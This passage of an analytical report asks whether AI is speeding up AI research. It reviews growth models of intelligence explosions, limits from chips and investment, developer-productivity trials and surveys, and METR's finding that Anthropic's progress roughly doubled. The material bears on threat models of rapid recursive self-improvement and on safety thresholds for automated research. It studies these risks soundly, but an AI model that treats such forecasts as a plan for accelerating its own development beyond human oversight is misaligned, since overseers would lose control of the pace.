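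Davidson thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, which puts the maximum research speed at about 30 times the present speed or higher. In that range, as the table shows, scarce compute reduces the speed-up modestly with 100 times the labour and enormously with 100,000 times. He gives a 10–40% chance that algorithmic efficiency could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new chips. His range for σ is an informed guess based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. If it is roughly right, a shortage of chips would limit how far research can speed up but wouldn't prevent a large initial acceleration.

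### How short can a round of improvement get?

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for results. It can run many experiments at once, but if each new model must finish training before it can help design the next, those training runs have to happen one after another. Epoch AI found that training times for leading language models have grown about 40% a year since 2020. It expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that make little economic sense.

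A take-off would give companies a reason to reverse this trend, because a model that takes nine months to train might be outdated by the time it is finished. Eth and Davidson suggest splitting each efficiency gain between shorter training and a more capable model. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make the next run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for capability. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the last, the total never exceeds eight months, however many runs there are. At 90%, the limit is 20 months. They therefore expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

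That conclusion assumes that the runs can keep getting shorter. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord examines what happens if they can't. He calls the time one round of improvement takes the generation time. Suppose the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds would last 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on, so infinitely many of them would fit into 12 months. If each round added the same amount to the AI's capability, however small, the total would pass every finite level before the year was over. On a graph, the curve would climb towards a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote.

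Now suppose no round can take less than a month. The rounds then last 6, 3, 1.5, 1, 1, 1 months and so on, so four finish in the first year and 12 in each later year. A finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, so the curve has no vertical asymptote, no matter how much each round adds.

Ord proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if the gains add up without limit and the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time. The rounds must therefore shrink towards zero quickly enough. For example, if each round lasts six months divided by its number, the rounds take 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months, and eventually become as short as one likes. But their total length still grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity in finite time.

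Growth can still be faster than exponential. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every month. If an AI's capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after and so on, it would eventually overtake any exponential curve but remain finite on every date. Its doubling time would shrink towards zero even if each round still took a month, because later rounds would contain more and more doublings. In the growth equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity within a finite time. Once Ord accounts for the length of the rounds, growth that accelerates but never reaches infinity becomes the normal case.

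By Ord's account, a round of improvement can take seconds for an agent's harness, but it takes months for pretraining and decades for a successor to the machines that print today's best chips. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements if the slower parts of AI development stay the same. He therefore finds it plausible that progress would start at a steady human pace, then accelerate as AI shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle at a much faster but steady percentage rate, and finally level off near some limit on capability.

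A lower limit on the length of a round doesn't rule out a sudden take-off. In the example with one-month rounds, if each round doubled the AI's efficiency, efficiency would grow 4,096-fold in the second year. If rounds took at least two months, it would grow at most 64-fold that year. The speed of take-off therefore depends heavily on the shortest practical round, and nobody knows how long that is.

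### How fast can chips, power and investment grow?

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it increases by only about 80% in six months, so a take-off that lasted months would have to get most of its gains from better software on existing chips. Over five years, the same rate would give almost 400 times as much computing power, which could sustain a gradual take-off even if the software loop were weak.

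The leading companies have grown faster than the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year.

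Part of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their computing power could grow only slightly faster than the world's supply.

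Money is a tighter limit. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, and each dollar buys roughly 30% more computing power than a year earlier. To keep quadrupling computing power, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year. Even doubling it annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would mean $8 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2034, more than the world economy produces today. Epoch AI concludes that the present pace can't last unless AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

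Local opposition also slows data-centre construction somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years, which is small compared with yearly investment of nearly $1 trillion.

Anthropic's revenue has grown enough that it could cover the cost of the company's computing power, though Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other expenses. It expected revenue of $4.5 billion and expenses of $9.7 billion in 2025, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI. Computing power alone cost about $6.8 billion, about 50% more than its revenue. By May 2026, its revenue was approaching a rate of $45 billion a year, or about $11 billion a quarter. Epoch AI noted that month that Anthropic's computing bill would reportedly double in the second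 quarter, to about $6 billion.

The whole industry is much further from paying for its own expansion. Anthropic's $45 billion is less than a twentieth of the yearly investment in chips and data centres. Cloud companies are putting most of their operating profits into this investment, and AI developers still rely largely on outside investors. Continued growth therefore depends on expectations of future revenue, which could change quickly. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and it can't triple its spending many more times without an extraordinary rise in revenue.

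A slowdown in investment wouldn't stop progress. If spending stayed constant, companies would keep adding chips for years, the chips would improve, and researchers could still train new models. But the number of chips would grow more slowly, so ECI scores would also rise more slowly unless better algorithms made up the difference.

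## How much faster do AI researchers work with AI?

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the feedback loop's strength depends heavily on uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI. Randomised trials are the most reliable way to measure uplift. The best-known trials studied programmers who maintain open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Their work overlaps with AI research.

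### Trials with experienced programmers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 programmers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

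Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The slowdown is now out of date. Anthropic says Claude 3.7 Sonnet could handle tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, so many of the trial's tasks were near or beyond its limit. Becker and colleagues also warned that much of the slowdown came from features of the setting and might not occur elsewhere. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what people believed and what happened matters more today, because most newer evidence consists of people's own estimates.

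METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The table shows the results of both trials converted into uplift, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Second trial, 10 of the same programmers | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
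| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |

The second trial's results, taken at face value, are compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true uplift was larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that gained most from AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

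One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Suppose a programmer has one such task and ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time. All eleven take 40 hours by hand and 22 hours with AI, an uplift of 1.8. If the programmer leaves the long task out of the trial, there is no measured uplift.

Timing the work also became difficult. People who use AI agents often do something else while an agent is running, so they can't easily say how long each task took.

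*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, adjusts an overall speed-up of 6% for differences between tasks and between developers. The adjusted estimate is 20%, using values chosen to favour a high result. Any such correction requires a guess about how much AI would have helped with tasks that nobody submitted. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models probably sped programmers up meaningfully, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

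### Models against human researchers

Benchmarks avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, because the model and the person each attempt the same task alone. But they measure what a model can do by itself, which may differ greatly from how much it helps a person.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The test shows that Mythos Preview is far better than a person at this kind of optimisation, but the 52-fold figure depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Developers have already optimised the code for their largest training runs, so the possible gains there are much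 smaller.

In another experiment, closer to real research, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how to use a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the stronger model ended up no better than its supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power.

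The comparison was uneven because two people working normal hours for a week put in only about 80 hours. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people chose the problem and how to score it. Even so, $18,000 is a small sum for an AI company, and agents can work in parallel in a way two researchers can't.

Models have also become good at reproducing published research results. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can do this when given a paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had essentially solved the benchmark.

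In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on METR's tests of publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, partly because most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less. METR later added longer tasks, but by early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of those too.

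AI is still weak at complex debugging, though it sometimes succeeds. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude found the setting that caused the crashes in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken a person two to three days. The company chose this example, so it doesn't show how often Claude succeeds.

AI models are also weak at choosing what to do next. Anthropic searched its researchers' sessions with Claude for moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, as better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of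 the time.

These figures overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because Anthropic picked 129 moments when a person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that models' research judgement is improving, but Anthropic would have to pick the moments at random to find out whether it matches a researcher's.

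### What people say about their own work

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, PhD students and company founders. Their median estimates were that AI made their work 3 times faster and between 1.4 and 2 times more valuable, depending on how METR worded the question about value.

The answers differ partly because people take on different work when they have AI. For example, a researcher might use AI to finish her usual 40 hours of work in 30, then spend the other ten building charts and running extra checks. The extra work would have taken her 90 hours by hand, but it is worth only as much to the project as 20 hours of her usual work. Her week's output would have taken 130 hours without AI, so she is 3.25 times as fast. But that output is worth 60 hours of her usual work, only 1.5 times as much as she produced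 before.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that wouldn't have been done without Claude, so they didn't save four years of work.

Estimates of value can also be too high. Seven people in METR's survey gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. METR could examine public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew about the first trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

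The best-known figure from inside an AI company is higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded extra work like the 800 fixes. But Anthropic suspects that many respondents didn't think carefully about this restriction, and expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

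Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note that Anthropic's surveys show uplift in coding rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. They think employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that a constant bias couldn't produce such a steep rise. That is a good reason to believe that uplift has grown. However, the bias may have grown too, because better models let people do more work they would never have done by hand. Kokotajlo's median estimate of coding uplift was 2.

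An earlier Anthropic survey had faults that could make AI look less capable than it was. The company's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on this survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The survey's most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

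METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The heading above the question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. Anthropic also asked the five people whose answers implied more risk to clarify. One of them never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting this person as a "no".

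METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It also objected that AI could speed up research enormously before it could fully replace a researcher. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

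### Lines of code and computing power

Companies can measure activity without asking anyone's opinion. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's new code in early 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there added 8 times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

Claude's share of the code doesn't show how much more the engineers get done. The share would be 80% if they wrote as much as before and Claude added four times that amount, but also if the total stayed the same and Claude wrote 80% of it. The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding measures an input to research rather than how much research gets done. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and large multiples are easy to reach from such a low base.

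The eightfold rise in lines of code does measure output, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what it might mean for research. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and now produce *M* times as much code and the same amount of everything else, then in a simple economic model

uplift = M^β

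If researchers spend half their time coding, an eightfold rise gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa shows that this result hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. It depends much more on β, the share of time spent coding. The uplift would be 1.9 if that share were 30%, and 4.3 if it were 70%.

The formula also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the rise in code is 4.4-fold after adjusting for the extra lines, and the uplift is about 2. But AI probably helps with other parts of the job too, which would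 raise the figure. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

To account for the chips that experiments need, Kwa cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that, if computing power stays the same, the overall speed-up is roughly the uplift raised to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.5 then makes research as a whole only 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require an uplift of 3.5. This helps explain how Anthropic's employees could report a fourfold gain while the company's system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the effect on overall progress "well short of" a doubling.

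Using Kwa's and Greenblatt's figures instead of the fourfold uplift in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation lowers the estimated strength of the feedback loop from 0.56 to about 0.2. Both estimates are averages that may understate what the newest models add.

People also remain a bottleneck. Anthropic found that once Claude was producing much more code, engineers couldn't review it quickly enough. Claude now checks every proposed change, and the company estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The checks can therefore reduce engineers' reviewing work, but human review is still needed.

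### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive trial would take place inside an AI company and measure research results instead of hours or lines of code. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams models of different strength. This would avoid the main problem with METR's second trial, because nobody would have to work without AI. It would measure the benefit of a better model, which the feedback loop depends on, but not the total benefit of using AI.

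The company would set the goals before assigning the models, so that no team could pick problems that suited its model. One goal could be to reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Judges who didn't know which model each team had used would test whether the team's method also worked on a larger scale.

The number of teams needed depends on how much their results normally vary. Suppose about two-thirds of teams with the same tools would get within a factor of 1.65 of the typical result. The trial would then need about ten teams per group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling in productivity, and about 120 per group to have the same chance of detecting a 20% gain. A large company could therefore detect a dramatic effect but could easily miss a small one. Another drawback is that teams would have to keep their discoveries from each other until the trial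 ended.

METR suggests cheaper improvements, such as surveying managers, who may judge the value of their teams' work more accurately than the employees do. Another is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and then take it away from some of them. In METR's survey, where the question was hypothetical, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep it.

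Outsiders can't run most of these tests or check the results without a company's help. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that figure also reflects changes in the company's chips and staff.

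## Is AI progress itself speeding up?

Faster work by researchers doesn't guarantee faster progress, because the extra work may be less important or may have to wait for chips. A more direct approach is to measure whether a company's models are improving faster than before, as METR did in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores. The scores covered unreleased models, which METR didn't test itself.

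Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate either.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result also depends on assumptions about the spread of difficulty among the tasks. Other assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

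The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR considered two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 could be too low.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

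Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published index scores are therefore much stronger evidence that progress sped up than that AI caused the speedup.

### What does "twice as fast" mean?

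METR compared Anthropic's present progress with its past progress. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had instead compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. It said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

Both statements can be true. If the rate of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have run at 1.2 times the old rate. AI then makes progress about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be.

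However, the public report was worded more confidently than the private one. Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The distinction matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. She reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a companion review, METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic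 risk from the company's July models was low.

### A steeper trend or a single jump?

One unusually large improvement can look like a lasting speed-up in progress. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, but one new model adds an extra 15. The index rises 30 points that year, then returns to its usual 15 the next.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped at Claude Mythos Preview with no lasting change in speed. The scores of newer internal models make that view much harder to defend, and they raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

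A jump and a steeper trend could both have happened. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. Allowing ten weeks for a new model to affect research raised that figure to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The graph has too few models, and their scores are too uncertain, to establish exactly what happened.

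The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If its normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

### Does a doubled pace require a tenfold uplift?

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that AI must be making researchers far more than twice as fast. Her reasoning has three steps.

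1. *Algorithms must speed up more than overall progress.* Capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each used to triple every year, so effective compute grew ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, or 81-fold growth. If training compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold. That is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3 times the old pace, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

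2. *Labour must speed up more than algorithms.* Researchers also need experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour gets a boost, the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. A pace of 2 to 3 therefore takes a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

3. *The uplift must keep growing.* Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Since the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, AI has to supply ever more extra labour to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the necessary uplift at perhaps 10.

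A tenfold uplift of this kind gives each researcher ten days to think, write and program per calendar day, which isn't the same as hiring nine more people for every researcher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration" and describes even a fourfold uplift as very unlikely for the models Anthropic had at the time.

The conclusion depends heavily on the size of the acceleration. The table below applies the first two steps to several possible values, assuming that training compute and algorithms previously contributed equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

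| Overall progress, compared with the old rate | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

The range that METR considers plausible therefore covers uplifts from under 3 to 25. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 for Anthropic's researchers in the second quarter of 2026 is close to the top row. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, other factors would have raised overall progress to 1.2 times its earlier rate and algorithmic progress to 1.4 times. AI would then have had to raise algorithmic progress from 1.4 to 3 times its earlier rate, which requires an uplift of about 5.

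The square-root rule is also uncertain. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 lowers the required uplift from the 9 in the table to about 7, while counting labour as only a third of research effort raises it to 27. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, no uplift may be large enough. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of algorithmic progress, so a tripling would need another cause.

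Cotra's third step could change the answer most. If λ and β both equal 1 in the growth equation, and algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, AI must first supply an uplift of 4 to double the pace of algorithmic progress. After six months at that pace, the required uplift grows to 12. Tripling the pace requires an uplift of 9 at first and 81 six months later. Nobody at Anthropic reports an uplift close to 81. If these assumptions are roughly right, the acceleration from AI has been smaller than a tripling or has lasted less than six months. If returns to research are higher than 1, AI could have accelerated progress more with less uplift.

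Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift agrees well with informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster. The polls don't strongly confirm that figure, because staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, METR treated the result as very loose evidence, and people have overestimated their uplift before. A tenfold uplift is possible, but the published evidence is also compatible with an uplift of 3 to 5.

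### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also use AI agents heavily, so if agents were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, those two companies should have accelerated somewhat too.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

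Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, seemed to take a different view. In an interview that The News International reported in November 2026, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been describing newer developments. AI could also contribute a great deal without speeding up progress. When ideas get harder to find, a company needs more research effort every year to keep the same pace, and AI may now supply much of the increase. The October report is still better evidence on speed because it compares measurements over time, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement about causes.

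In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said that the company's agents could now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to rise more slowly than coding speed or the number of experiments.

A second OpenAI report followed in November. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) argues that the report's figures count against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of AI had increased about tenfold since July, and code per person had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing.

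This would be expected if researchers didn't have enough chips for their experiments. The count may also fail to show whether experiments got better or larger. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people there used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. The difference between the companies could therefore be real, but OpenAI's figures make it less likely that agents alone can double the pace of progress at any company that adopts them.

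### The public capability index

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the highest ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, as *The Epoch Brief* reported that month. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it about a week later.

These scores are above the earlier trend, but not by as much as a doubling would imply. GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a score of 150 by definition. Growth of 14 points a year from there would give a score of about 168 in early November 2026. If the rate had doubled to 28 points a year at the end of October 2025, the record would have been about 182. A score of 174 implies a rate about 1.4 or 1.5 times the old one. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two models, but it is close to METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers.

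Unreleased models could be further ahead than public ones, but companies had unreleased models in earlier years too. An acceleration would be missing from the public trend only if the gap between internal and public models has grown.

### Time horizons and their limits

METR's time horizons are also growing fast. METR used to estimate that they doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons* put the new pace at about tenfold a year, a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

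However, doublings of the time horizon don't always represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human working time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

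By METR's estimates, Claude's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to about an hour in February 2025, a 15-fold increase in eleven months. Over roughly the next year it rose another twelvefold, to 12 hours. The second increase was proportionally similar but may have required a larger improvement in ability, because much of the first came from the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

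Long tasks also leave more room for judgement, which is difficult to test. When Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements in November 2026, they included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept growing exponentially, while models remained weaker at judgement. Models designed new tests of AI ability, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

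Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, at a success rate of 80%, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. OpenAI's real-work horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

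Naam discusses the objection that part of this gap may come from impossible tasks, since nobody checks in advance that every request at work can be done. If 15% of requests were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. This could make the real-work horizon very short even for a capable model. It doesn't explain the slow growth from June to October as well, unless the share of impossible requests rose as people gave the agents more ambitious work. Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do unsupervised at work, but weaker evidence about whether progress is speeding up.

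### Reinforcement learning as a rival explanation

The strongest competing explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that the company made better use of a method its competitors had adopted earlier. In 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures of AI capability at about that time, though possibly less on tasks that are harder to check.

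After METR published its assessment, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change. Anthropic's progress then roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, at a different time. If coding agents had caused a second, separate acceleration, one might expect the best models to be improving four times as fast as before 2024, rather than twice as fast. No one credited agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

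This explanation fits the public scores well, as well as METR's view that factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. But it doesn't fully explain the timing at Anthropic, which released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before its progress sped up. Anthropic may have needed that time to expand its reinforcement learning, but the public data can't confirm this. METR also saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still thought AI was the main cause by October 2026, for reasons that are redacted.

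The two causes may have worked together. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks with automatic graders, and agents that write code well can help produce these. If so, it may be impossible to say exactly how much of the acceleration each caused.

If reinforcement learning is the main cause, the fast pace may not last. A company can raise the share of its training compute that goes to reinforcement learning from 5% to 50%, a tenfold increase, but after that it can at most double the share. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027.

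### More chips, more staff and a changing mix of companies

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but training compute is only part of what a company spends on research. Anthropic's total spending on computing power has also grown very fast, though much of the increase pays for serving customers. If some of it paid for more experiments, algorithms could have improved faster without help from AI.

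Hiring may also have contributed to the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. New staff need time to become productive, so people hired in 2025 could have raised the pace in 2026. But Anthropic was also growing fast before October 2025, so hiring explains the acceleration only if the research workforce began to grow faster or the new people were unusually good.

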